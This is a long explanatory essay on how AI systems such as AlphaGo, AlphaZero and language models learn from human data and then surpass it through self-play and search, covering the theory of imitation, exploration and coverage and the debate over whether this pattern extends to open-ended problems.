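# Learning from Human Experts and Going Beyond Them: How AI Systems Exceed Human Knowledge in Games, and Whether the Pattern Extends Further

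## The argument and the terms it uses

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best professional players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo had first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, and had then improved by playing against itself. Its move 37 in the second game startled the commentators. Dean recalls in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026) that they almost unanimously said no human would play it. Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since generalized from this history. They argue that a system first quickly absorbs the strategies people have already found, and then finds new ones. They also argue that these two steps explain why AI has progressed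 so fast, and that they will carry it past human ability in science, engineering and other work that has no final score.

### One board position

The position AlphaGo faced just before move 37 is enough to introduce the terms. AlphaGo was playing Black, and it was Black's turn. A Go player typically has about 250 possible moves per turn, compared with around 35 in chess, according to ITPro's *‘A definitive preview of the AI era’*. For games of around 150 moves, Dean estimates that the tree of possible continuations has roughly 10^360 nodes, too many for any computer to search. A program therefore has to guess which moves to examine and how good a position is without playing out every continuation.

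The system chooses moves using a policy, a function that takes a position s and assigns a probability, π(a | s), to each legal move a. It judges positions using a value function, v(s), which estimates how likely a position is to lead to a win. In AlphaGo, both were neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of parameters that are adjusted during training.

Imitation learning trains a policy on human data, meaning records of what people did or wrote. Training adjusts the network to give the moves people played higher probability; formally, it raises the sum of log π(a | s) over all recorded pairs of position s and move a. DeepMind trained a Go policy this way on about 30 million moves by strong players on an online server. The policy estimates what such a player would do, which is not necessarily what would win. It gave move 37 a probability of about 1 in 10,000. That figure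 is the network's estimate for strong online players, not a frequency counted from professional games, though retellings often present it as the chance that a professional would have played the move.

Reinforcement learning (RL) works without examples to copy. The system acts and receives a score, and behaviour that earned a higher score becomes more likely. In self-play, the opponents are copies or earlier versions of the system itself. AlphaGo's self-play used a basic rule called REINFORCE. For each move a that the policy π made in position s, the rule shifts the network's parameters in the direction z · ∇ log π(a | s), where z is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. This makes every move the policy made in a won game slightly more likely, including the poor ones, and every move it made in a lost game slightly less likely. It takes a great many games for these updates to favour good moves over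 the poor ones played alongside them.

The value function also came from self-play. The improved policy played another 30 million games against itself, and DeepMind fitted v(s) to one position from each game, minimising the squared difference between the estimate and the game's outcome. So v(s) estimates how often that policy would win against itself from s. Ideally, it would estimate the position's prospects against the strongest possible opponent, but there is no direct data for that.

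Search means examining possible continuations before choosing an action. AlphaGo uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of moves from the current position, rates the positions it reaches with the value function and fast simulated games, and credits those ratings to the moves that led there. The policy provides the prior, which is the set of probabilities a system gives to actions before search or further training. These probabilities determine what the search tries first. In this family of methods, the search favours moves with good results so far and adds a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the move's prior probability and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a natural-looking move has P = 0.3, an odd one has P = 0.0001, and they are otherwise equal. The search will try the natural move about 3,000 times before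 it tries the odd one. Such a prior delays unlikely moves without excluding them, so a longer search can partly make up for a narrow prior.

Thore Graepel, one of AlphaGo's principal developers, credits move 37 to search. In an essay that Sina Tech's *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026) summarises, he argues that the policy trained on human games would never have selected the move, and that the program chose it because it looked ahead and found that the move led to a better end of the game. The popular account credits self-play. By Dean's description, search, self-play and the human games all contributed. The imitation policy suggested the candidate moves, self-play produced the value function that rated the resulting positions, and the search combined the two.

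All of this training depends on a verifier, meaning anything that reliably scores an attempt. In Go, the rules are the verifier because they determine the winner at the end of the game without any expert's opinion. For a formal mathematical proof, the verifier is a proof checker, and for a computer program, it can be a set of tests. A value function differs from a verifier because it only forecasts the result during the game and can be wrong. AlphaGo had only such a forecast at move 37.

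The last term is the Elo rating, a measure of playing strength that comes from chess. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, where a win counts as one and a draw as a half. Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 200 points about 76%, and a lead of 400 points about 91%. AlphaGo's imitation policy, playing without search, won 11% of its games against Pachi, an open-source program. After self-play, it won 85%. By the formula, the policy was about 360 points below Pachi before self-play and about 300 points above it afterward, though a rating based on a single opponent is rough.

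### Three meanings of "beyond human"

A rating records who beats whom and leaves open how they do it. "Beyond human" can accordingly mean three quite different achievements.

The most modest way to exceed human experts is to make fewer mistakes with ideas that people already have. Every professional Go player knows how to count territory, but people get tired, misread long sequences and lose small points late in the game. A program that played only familiar moves and never made these mistakes could beat every human, but people who studied its games would find nothing new in them.

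Finding a new idea is a stronger achievement than winning, and proving it requires knowing what people had already tried. Go and chess are unusually good for checking this because players have long kept records of their games. In a field with patchy records, an idea may look new only because the observer has not seen it before.

A system can also show that an accepted human judgement was wrong. Move 37 is usually described as a new idea, but it is at least as good an example of this. AlphaGo placed its stone on the fifth line from the edge, and Sina Tech reports that professionals would ordinarily consider this close to wasting a move. Experts could see the move and had a reason to reject it. AlphaGo's win does not prove them wrong, since it might have won in spite of the move. A fair test would start from the same position, compare the results of move 37 with those of the moves professionals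 preferred, and use a judge stronger than those professionals. Go allows such a test because strong programs can play out a position many times and the rules determine each result. A physician who thinks a standard treatment is mistaken cannot test it this way and must wait for a trial.

### Four claims

The two-step argument contains four claims, and any of them could be false while others are true.

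1. Capture: human data brings a system quickly to the level of human experts, because the data contain strategies that people have already found.
2. Extension: self-play or search then carries the system past that level.
3. Pace: capture and extension together explain why AI has progressed as fast as it has.
4. Transfer: the same will happen on open-ended problems, for which no agreed and quickly computed score says whether an attempt is good.

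The capture claim is less obvious than it sounds. AlphaGo's imitation policy learned from 30 million moves by strong players, yet it lost about nine games in ten to Pachi, a program that rarely beat the strongest amateurs. Copying good players' moves was not enough to match their strength, presumably because those players also read ahead, and a game record contains only the moves they chose. "Quickly" also needs a comparison, and the natural one is with a system that starts without human data, as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero did in 2017. If such a system gets just as far, human data is convenient but not a necessary first stage.

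The extension claim joins self-play and search with "or", but the two work differently. Self-play changes the policy and the value function, so the gain remains even when the program answers immediately. Search finds a better move in the current position, but the program must repeat the search next time unless further training stores the result. Dwarkesh Patel, introducing his interview with the engineer Eric Jang in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Building AlphaGo from scratch*, gives a reason why combining the two is so effective in Go. Search proposes a better action at every move, which gives training a precise target. In a language model, simple RL provides only one result per attempt, which makes it hard to determine which of more than 100,000 words or word-pieces produced the right answer.

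The pace claim is about causes. Even if capture and extension both happened, chips also got faster, funding grew and training methods improved over the same years, so testing the claim requires some way to separate these effects. The transfer claim is a forecast. It depends on the other three claims but doesn't follow from them, because every success in Go involved a verifier, and open-ended problems by definition lack one of that kind.

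### A ladder, a ceiling or a special case

The best-known use of the two-step story is in Leopold Aschenbrenner's book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team and released the essay on 4 June 2024, as Kannegieter (2024) notes in *AI Timelines and National Security*, a critique of the essay's assumptions. In the opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner uses the story to answer the worry that developers will run out of text for training large language models. These models begin as base models, which developers train to predict the next word or word-piece, called a token, in an enormous body of text. Aschenbrenner thought that this text was running out. Meta had already trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, and Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web, contains only about 30 trillion after simple removal of duplicates.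 Developers can repeat the same text, but according to research he cites, repetition has almost no benefit after 16 passes.

He took AlphaGo as a model for getting past this "data wall". The program first learned by imitating expert games, then became superhuman by playing millions of games against itself. Language models had a similar foundation in imitation but lacked an equivalent of self-play. On this view, human data is indispensable up to a certain level of ability and no help above it. His positive case rests on how people study. A model in training skims a dense mathematics textbook once, quickly, while a student reads a few pages, thinks them over, talks to friends, tries the exercises, fails, and tries again until the material makes sense. He saw self-play, RL and synthetic data (training text that models produce themselves) as attempts to give models that second way of learning,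 and he expected some simple version to work because simple versions so often had in the past. He also thought that models could gain a great deal from more time to think. A 2021 study by Jones had found that in the board game Hex, about 16 times more computation during play could replace about 10 times more computation in training.

Aschenbrenner makes weaker claims about the pattern than some people who repeat it. He attributes the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 to growth in effective computation of 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude, and to techniques that made the models more useful, such as letting them work through a problem step by step. AlphaGo is not part of that explanation, so the essay supports the pace claim only as a prediction about the years after 2024. He also says that progress might stall if nobody found the missing step. He supports the transfer claim with an analogy and a record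 of obstacles overcome, but neither shows how to score an attempt at a problem that has no rules.

Graepel doubts that language models have the missing step even now. He concedes that letting a model write out its reasoning before it answers has brought gains, especially in mathematics and programming, but he regards the written steps as more next-token prediction, with no separate mechanism that weighs alternatives as AlphaGo's search did. He has left DeepMind to build a system that would have one, so he has a stake in the answer. Sina Tech also reports a reply from David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto, who observed that Graepel's complaints, including that models keep no inspectable record of what they believe and make up explanations afterwards, apply to people too. Graepel answered that people also reason badly unaided and need pen and paper and the scientific method. Duvenaud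 concluded that a language model with similar aids should then qualify. If he is right, whether today's models have AlphaGo's second step depends less on the networks than on what engineers build around them.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, accept in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level. They see two obstacles to going further. The first is the training data, which does not include theorems that nobody has proved yet. Models have also used up, or will soon use up, most of the material that could still improve a strong system. The second is the scoring, which would remain an obstacle even if text were unlimited. Developers often train language models on ratings from people who judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. A system that learns from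 such ratings cannot discover a strategy that the raters fail to appreciate, because the ratings will push it away from that strategy. For example, a panel of professionals scoring AlphaGo's moves as they were played would have marked down its fifth-line stone.

They propose "grounded rewards", which are scores based on an action's consequences. A person who has eaten a cake can report whether it was good, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe. In other tasks, the score might be an exam result, a resting heart rate or the measured strength of a material. They support this with a historical argument. A system trained to reason like people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each of these ways of thinking by making predictions and running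 experiments, which imitation could not have replaced. Such progress is "beyond human" in the sense of overturning an accepted judgement, and this argument is the strongest part of their case. It is also compatible with a large role for human data at the start, since each generation of scientists learned the old theory before replacing it.

The paper is inconsistent about how firm the ceiling is. It first says that imitation on its own "likely cannot" reach superhuman intelligence across many important subjects, but later says that systems built around human data cannot go beyond existing human knowledge. Its leading example, DeepMind's formal mathematics program AlphaProof, fits the softer claim, and also the ladder, because it started with human data. AlphaProof began with around a hundred thousand human-made proofs, then used RL with a proof checker to generate a hundred million more,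 about a thousand times as many.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge the difficulty with the transfer claim. They write that the RL systems of the 2010s never moved from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended ones with many ill-defined rewards, and that researchers turned to human data because it offered a way to do this. Silver and Sutton instead propose a reward that adapts. A network would select and combine measurable signals to suit what a user wants (heart rate, sleep and steps for someone who wants to get fitter), and the user's later satisfaction would correct the choice. They present this as a sketch and grant that it does not guarantee that the system pursues the right aim. They also note that where learning depends on physical trials, as with new drugs, it can go no faster than the trials.

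Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, on the more radical reading. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that the London-based company was registered in November 2025 and that Silver sees language models as fundamentally limited because they build on human knowledge. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, its investors Huang and Lin describe a system meant to discover all knowledge through its own experience, and summarize the method as "No pre-training. No imitation." This would remove the first of AlphaGo's two steps in every field at once, including language. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion in April 2026, and that it has hired several people who worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video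 game StarCraft II. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, according to *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). The money, hires and hardware show how seriously Silver and his backers take the idea, but only a trained system could provide evidence that it works.

Sutton too has a new venture, Oak Lab, which he founded with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. The summary of their interview in Sequoia's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* shows a disagreement within the ceiling camp. Sutton and Javed hold that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, whereas Huang and Lin say that Silver's system will learn "in a world built to teach it". Sutton and Javed also call synthetic data a big mistake, though Aschenbrenner considered it one of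 the most likely ways past the data wall. All of them want AI to move beyond imitation, but they disagree about whether imitation should come first and where the new experience should come from.

The philosopher Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, describes a difference in generality between game-playing systems and language models that gets little attention in either the ladder or the ceiling. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he recalls that the most advanced general-purpose systems in 2019 were RL systems like AlphaGo Zero, which passed the human level at Go by playing enormous numbers of games against itself. He says RL could do this in Go, StarCraft and the video game Dota because there was an objective way to rate really good play. But these systems were narrow. AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, played chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, a range its makers were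 proud of, but it could not play card games or do anything that was not a game. Language models then became far more general by learning from human text, thousands of times more general than AlphaZero by Ord's loose estimate. The text also gave them a knowledge of human values that Go programs lacked.

If Ord is right, skill above the human level came from an objective score, while breadth across human subjects came from human writing. Success with each does not show that one system can have both, and a superhuman scientist would require combining them, which AlphaGo did not do. Ord is explaining what changed after 2019 and does not claim that combining them is impossible. Some of the narrowness he describes was specific to AlphaZero, since other RL systems matched or beat people at poker and Stratego, where players cannot see everything. But the rules of those games still determine who wins,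 so his main point holds.

### Which evidence bears on which claim

Controlled comparisons are the most direct test of the capture claim. Researchers train one system with human data and another without, keep everything else as similar as they can, and see which learns faster and which ends up stronger. Such comparisons are practical in games, but a result from Go may not hold in domains where random first attempts almost never succeed.

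For the extension claim, theory can establish whether and under what conditions a learner can surpass its teachers, but not how often those conditions occur in practice. Ratings and match results show that a program is stronger, but it may be stronger only because it makes fewer mistakes. To find new ideas, researchers have to examine the trained systems and compare what they do with the human record. If professionals adopt a program's moves and play better as a result, they have learned something from it, but adoption alone is weaker evidence because players also follow fashion. In language models the claim is narrower, because some researchers think that RL only makes a model produce more often the solutions that the base model could already produce. They test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, because a base model that finds a solution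 even once in a thousand attempts could already produce it.

The claim about pace has to rely on the historical record of how long machines took in each field to go from beginner to expert, and then to surpass experts. Nobody can rerun that history with the same computers and no human data, so growing computing power could still explain the record even if it fit the two-step story perfectly.

Reports of discoveries outside games are relevant to the transfer claim, but their strength as evidence depends on the verifier. A new theorem accepted by a proof checker shows that extension can happen outside games, but formal mathematics, like Go, has an exact test of success. A result in medicine, policy or basic science would be much stronger evidence for the claim, but also much harder to recognise, because experts can disagree for years about whether such a result is any good.

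## Theory: how a learner can become better than its teachers

A system that only copies its teachers seems bound to be no better than the best of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a version of this. Suppose k experts produce the training data, and an expert picked at random answers each question x. Let fᵢ(y | x) be the probability that expert i gives answer y. A learner with unlimited data and a flexible enough network then ends up with the average of the experts:

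f̄(y | x) = (1/k) · Σᵢ fᵢ(y | x)

If the learner draws its answers from this average, its expected score is the average of the experts' expected scores, so it cannot exceed the best expert's. More data would not help, because the proof already assumes unlimited data.

The proof applies to a learner that makes the experts' mistakes as often as the experts do. If 60% of players would find the right move in some position and 40% would blunder, such a learner blunders there 40% of the time, while a learner that has the same probabilities but always plays the most common move never does.

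### Outvoting mistakes

A learner that plays the most common move among human players in effect follows their majority vote. Suppose the players must choose between two moves, and each player is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. With three players, the majority is right if all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) or exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), which makes 64.8%. With five players the figure is 68.3%, and it approaches 100% as more players are added. But if all the players are wrong in the same 40% of positions, the majority is right only 60% of the time, even with a thousand players.

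In a trained network, the sampling temperature τ controls how closely the output follows such a vote. The program usually raises each probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. At τ = 1 nothing changes. At τ = 0.1, if two moves have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the first rises to 0.983, and as τ approaches zero the program always plays the most probable move. Zhang and colleagues prove that a copy can beat its best teacher at low temperature if and only if always choosing the most probable answer beats that teacher.

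They tested this in chess, using three training sets drawn from about a billion human games played on the server Lichess in 2023. The sets were limited to players rated at most 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively on Glicko-2, a rating scale related to Elo. On each set they trained a network with 50 million parameters to predict the next character of the written game. They did not give the networks the rules, a view of the board or a reward for winning. Each network then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess engine, at three of its weaker settings.

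At a temperature of 0.001, the network trained on players rated up to 1000 reached about 1450, and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 reached about 1500. At a temperature of 1, neither exceeded its teachers, as the proof predicts. Most of the benefit came from a few positions. For the network trained on the weakest players, the low temperature raised the chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, by Stockfish's estimate, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea of a vote, since weak players lose through occasional blunders and different players blunder in different positions.

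The network trained on players up to 1500 did not beat its cap. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity, and they found that moves in common positions varied less in the training sets with higher caps. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on only three training sets. The two successful networks also stopped near 1500, so a limit on what a small network can learn from written games might produce the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues state that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can produce novel solutions that human experts could not devise. Their networks went "beyond human" only in the sense, described above, of making fewer mistakes with familiar ideas.

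Shared errors are harder to remove. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) gives an exact formula for a simple case, in which a student fits a linear model with d inputs to n answers from a teacher. The student's expected excess error is

δᵀΣδ + v · d / (n − d − 1)

where δ is the teacher's systematic error (the gap between the coefficients behind the teacher's answers and the true ones), Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, and v is the variance of the teacher's random slips. With ten inputs and v = 1, the second term falls from 0.1 with 111 examples to 0.001 with 10,011. The first term stays the same however many examples the student sees. If professional Go players' dislike of early fifth-line moves is a mistake, it is a systematic one. Imitation would reproduce it, and a low temperature would make it stronger.

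### Teachers who know different things

Experts also differ in what they know. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, studied this by training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on text that simulated experts wrote about fictional people and places. In one test, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at temperature zero, but stayed near 20% at temperature 1. The experts could be right collectively even though each was wrong about most facts, because their false beliefs were scattered over many alternatives and the true answer only had to be more common than any one of them.

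A copy can exceed the cap even without a vote if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer always answers legal questions correctly and cryptography questions wrongly, while a cryptographer does the reverse. On a test split equally between the two subjects, each scores 50%. If each writes 90% of the text on their own subject, a faithful copy of all the text scores 90%. This breaks the first proof's assumption that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. For two experts, Abreu and colleagues prove that a copy can surpass both only if, on average, the one who is better on a question is also more likely to write about it.

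*Mixture of Masters* (2026) does something similar in chess by training separate networks on the games of individual grandmasters and learning which to use in each position. The combined system scored up to three points higher than a single network made by averaging their parameters. It also beat an otherwise identical system whose networks had learned from randomly shuffled games, so some of the benefit came from real differences between the players.

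A third way past the cap is to combine knowledge from different experts. If one expert knows who founded a company and another knows where that founder was born, a model that has learned both facts may be able to name the birthplace of the company's founder, though neither expert could. Abreu and colleagues tested models on two-step questions of this kind, whose answers follow directly from what the experts wrote. Going further is harder, at least in chess. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes a network that still followed the rules in very unfamiliar positions but struggled when it needed long-term planning or a novel strategy, as in Horde, a variant in which one side has only pawns.

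### Search as a better teacher

A learner can also make a better teacher out of itself. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, call their method expert iteration. Each round has four steps:

1. The current policy plays against itself, which supplies positions to study.
2. In each position, a tree search looks ahead, using the policy to decide which moves to examine, and arrives at a choice that is usually better than the policy's first guess.
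3. Training adjusts the policy to imitate the search's choice.
4. The improved policy guides the next round of searches, so they start from better suggestions.

The policy still learns by imitation, and in any one round the search it copies limits how good it can become. But the search improves with the policy, so the limit rises from round to round.

Their experiments used Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. They first trained a network to imitate an ordinary tree search that ran 10,000 simulations per move. After training on 400,000 example moves, the network won 87 of 162 games against that search without doing any search itself. When they used the network to guide a search, it won 97% of its games against the ordinary search, a lead of about 600 points by the Elo formula. Consulting the network doubled the time each search took, but this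 explains little of the gain. An ordinary search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of its games against the original, a lead of about 40 points.

The network's strength also depends on what it learns to copy. Anthony and colleagues trained one version on the single move the search chose and another on the share of simulations the search gave to each move. Both predicted the search's choice about equally well, but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger. It had learned which alternatives were nearly as good as the chosen move, so its errors were less serious.

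*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) classes both expert iteration and AlphaZero as approximate policy iteration, which repeatedly replaces a policy with an improved one. If the move values were exact, choosing a more valuable move in every position could never make the policy worse, but estimated values don't guarantee this. The search may choose a bad move because the network's estimate for the resulting position is too high, and training will then copy the mistake into the policy until game results correct the estimate.

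### AlphaZero's rule and its training loss

AlphaZero's search runs many simulations from the current position. At each position s along the way, it takes the move a with the highest total of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N / (1 + n(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through move a, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. P(s, a) is the prior for a. N is the number of simulations that have already chosen a move at s, n(s, a) is how many of them chose a, and the constant c sets the weight of exploration.

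After each game of self-play, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, training adjusts the network to reduce this loss for the positions in the game:

l = (z − v)² − Σₐ w(a) · log π(a | s) + k · ‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game (−1, 0 or +1), v is the network's prediction of z from position s, w(a) is the share of simulations that the search gave to move a, and π(a | s) is the network's policy. θ is all the network's parameters, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and k is a small constant that discourages large parameters. The first term trains the value function to match actual results. The second is the imitation objective that AlphaGo used on human games, with the search's move shares in place of the human experts' moves. The loss doesn't use human data, so the same loop can start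 from a network trained on human games or from random parameters.

### How a prior helps and hinders

Suppose a search runs 10,000 simulations in a position with 250 legal moves. If the prior gives every move the same probability and all the moves look equally good, each gets about 40 simulations. If the prior concentrates on five sensible moves, each of those gets about 2,000, enough to look much further ahead. In the Dwarkesh Podcast, Jang similarly says that nearly all the continuations explored by an unguided search are worthless, because only a few moves lead to good positions.

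But if the best move is outside those five, the prior makes the search less likely to find it. Take a move with a prior of 0.0001 that the search has not yet tried, and let c = 1. After 10,000 simulations its exploration bonus is 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.01. The search will try it only if no other move's total is more than 0.01 above the value assumed for the untried move. Raising the bonus to 0.1 would take a million simulations. AlphaZero used 800 simulations per search in training, which gives a bonus below 0.003. AlphaGo's imitation policy gave move 37 a prior of about 0.0001, so a search of 800 simulations might well never have tried it.

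Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, show more generally how search weighs its prior against what it finds. The share of simulations each move receives approximates the policy that maximises average value minus a penalty for Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the prior, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities are from the prior's. The weight of this penalty shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of simulations, so search mostly follows the prior at first and mostly follows the values after many simulations. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) describes the same optimum as the policy that makes every move's total equal. Grill and colleagues also point out a further difficulty for training, which is that search improves the policy's target only for moves it has tried at least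 once.

Developers of language models often impose a similar penalty deliberately, to keep the model's text sensible and to stop it from exploiting flaws in the scoring. Let π₀(y | x) be the old policy's probability of answer y to question x, r(x, y) the reward, and β the weight of the penalty. The policy with the best balance of reward and penalty is

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

where the symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Suppose a correct answer has a probability of one in a million and earns a reward of 1, while all others earn 0. With β = 0.1 the ideal policy gives it about 2%, and with β = 0.05 it gives it 99.8%. So reinforcement learning (RL) can in principle make a very rare answer the usual one. An answer with probability zero stays at zero, whatever its reward.

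A network's probabilities are never exactly zero, but very small ones cause a similar problem in training. RL of the kind AlphaGo used, without search, learns only from actions the policy tries. An answer with a probability of one in a million will almost certainly not appear in a thousand attempts, so its reward will have no effect on training.

### Why noise works in Go

AlphaZero deals with this by adding random noise to the prior at the start of each search. Silver and colleagues scale the noise to the typical number of legal moves, and their setting for Go, 0.03, puts most of the noise on a few random moves each time. Suppose a quarter of the prior is noise and our neglected move receives a tenth of the noise. Its prior rises from 0.0001 to about 0.025, and its bonus after 800 simulations rises from less than 0.003 to about 0.7. The search then examines the move and, if it turns out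 badly, goes back to the others. Over millions of games, every reasonable move gets many such chances.

Noise works in Go because there are only a few hundred moves per turn and one odd move can be enough. Both sides then go back to playing well, and the value function can soon show whether the move was good. Noise can fail in far more ways in a long text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and nearly all are gibberish. Noise could still help if a proof needed only one unusual step and the model could finish the rest. But if the proof needs ten unusual steps in a row, each a choice among 250 options, random trying succeeds about once in 10^24 attempts. A checker that judges only the finished proof also gives no credit for getting the first nine steps right.

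Random exploration without search can do harm even in a board game. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) took a strong chess network that had learned to imitate a search and improved it through self-play, with the network choosing its moves without searching. The usual remedy for too little exploration, a bonus for spreading probability over all legal moves, made the network worse at finding checkmates of every length they tested. AlphaZero can use its search to reject a random move before playing it, but this network had to play any random move it picked.

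They replaced the bonus with a penalty for abandoning moves that the original network considered promising. After about 2,000 training steps, accuracy on 100,000 chess puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%. In the newly solved puzzles, the original network had ranked the winning move second or third. Training recovered no solution to which the original network had given a probability below about 0.05, which is 500 times the prior of 0.0001 considered above. The run was short and the penalty was designed to preserve the original candidates, so longer training or a search might find more.

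### How much must the base model already cover?

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) examines how far RL on a language model depends on the base model. It defines a coverage coefficient C as the largest ratio π*(y | x)/π₀(y | x) over all questions x and answers y, where π* is the ideal policy from the formula above and π₀ is the base model. If the ideal policy gives some answer a probability of 50% and the base model gives it one in a million, C is at least 500,000. C is roughly the number of answers one has to draw from the base model to get a good one by chance.

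They prove that, up to constant factors, any algorithm in their framework must draw at least

min(C, exp(R/β))

answers, where R is the largest possible reward. The second quantity appears because the penalty prevents the ideal policy from raising any answer's probability by more than a factor of exp(R/β). A good base model is therefore a condition for learning in reasonable time, since no training method in the framework can avoid this cost.

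The bound applies to computation, and the number of answers that need scoring can be much smaller. This matters when scoring is slow or expensive, as with human judges or experiments. An algorithm that deliberately seeks out informative answers can learn from few scores even when coverage is poor, but it still has to generate many candidates to find those answers. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that uses extra computation to choose which answers to try. It needs few scores, and its running time grows only polynomially with C. They also prove that methods which only add a reward for novelty to the training objective cannot match it.

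Exploring step by step can greatly reduce the computation a learner needs. Suppose a good answer takes 100 steps, and at each step the ideal policy is twice as likely as the base model to choose the right continuation. The ratio is 2 at each step but 2^100, or about 10^30, over the whole answer. Foster and colleagues show that the computation may depend on the smaller ratio if the learner can return to a partial answer and try different continuations. AlphaZero's tree search explores Go positions in much the same way. However, Foster and colleagues' proof requires the value of a partial answer to be a simple (linear) function of features the learner already has, which is a strong assumption for a half-finished mathematical argument.

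### What self-play is aiming at

The results so far assume that a higher score means a better answer. In self-play the score depends on the opponent, so it matters whether learning to beat copies of itself makes a program good at the game in general. In a two-player zero-sum game such as Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the standard for good play is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value, and a player using an equilibrium strategy will do at least that well, on average, against any opponent. A program that reaches such a strategy therefore has the same guarantee against people, even if it has never seen one play.

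Simple self-play may still fail to reach an equilibrium. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives rock-paper-scissors as an example of a game whose strategies beat one another in a cycle. A learner that trains only against its latest version can go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating its previous version each time without getting better overall. The equilibrium strategy is to choose among the three at random with equal probability. Many self-play methods therefore keep a population of earlier versions and choose training opponents from it.

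When players' interests overlap, an equilibrium may not be worth reaching. In the survey's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners serve two years each if both lie to the police and seven years each if both confess. If only one confesses, that prisoner serves one year and the other eight. Confessing is better for each prisoner whatever the other does, so copies of a learner trained to minimise their own sentences will learn to confess and serve seven years each.

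Other games have several equilibria, and strategies from different ones do not fit together. If all other drivers keep left, keeping left is best, and the same is true of the right. Copies of a program trained together may settle on either side and drive perfectly with each other, then crash among people who use the other side. The same problem can arise in zero-sum games with more than two players. In one such game, three players each name a partner, and any two who name each other take a stake from the third. Copies may learn that the first and second players always pair up. If people usually pair the second player with the third, the program loses every time it plays first. Game theorists call the choice among such outcomes equilibrium selection. More self-play does not solve this problem, because the rules do not determine which convention people follow, but human data can reveal it.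 The board game Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate alliances, is a well-known example. So records of human play sometimes help define success, as well as speeding up early learning.

### Whether real training meets the conditions

Each of these results depends on conditions that nobody can check from theory alone. The formulas don't show how many of the errors in human text are independent and how many are common misconceptions. Coverage is also hard to measure for unsolved problems, where it matters most, because calculating C requires the ideal policy and nobody knows the right answer. Sampling helps only a little. If 10,000 attempts all fail, the chance of success per attempt is probably below 0.03%, but it could be one in a million or practically zero, and that difference matters greatly to a developer.

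Real networks may do better than some of these results suggest. Foster and colleagues analyse a model in which RL adjusts only the weights on fixed features, as if training changed only the network's last layer. They cite some evidence that the later training of large models resembles this, but developers usually adjust every layer. When a network shares parameters across many answers, rewarding one answer can also raise the probability of related answers it has never tried. This could make a previously unreachable solution likely enough to be sampled, or it could spread a mistake. Researchers can find out which happens only by training systems. In Go, DeepMind was able to make the comparison directly by training programs with and without human games.

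## Go with and without human games

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) tested AlphaGo's imitation network on positions held back from its training data, which came from the online Go server KGS. The network's first choice matched the human player's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best result from other research groups. Hand-designed descriptions of the position contributed little, since a version given only the board and the move history reached 55.7%. When the network guided a search, small improvements in its accuracy made the program play much better.

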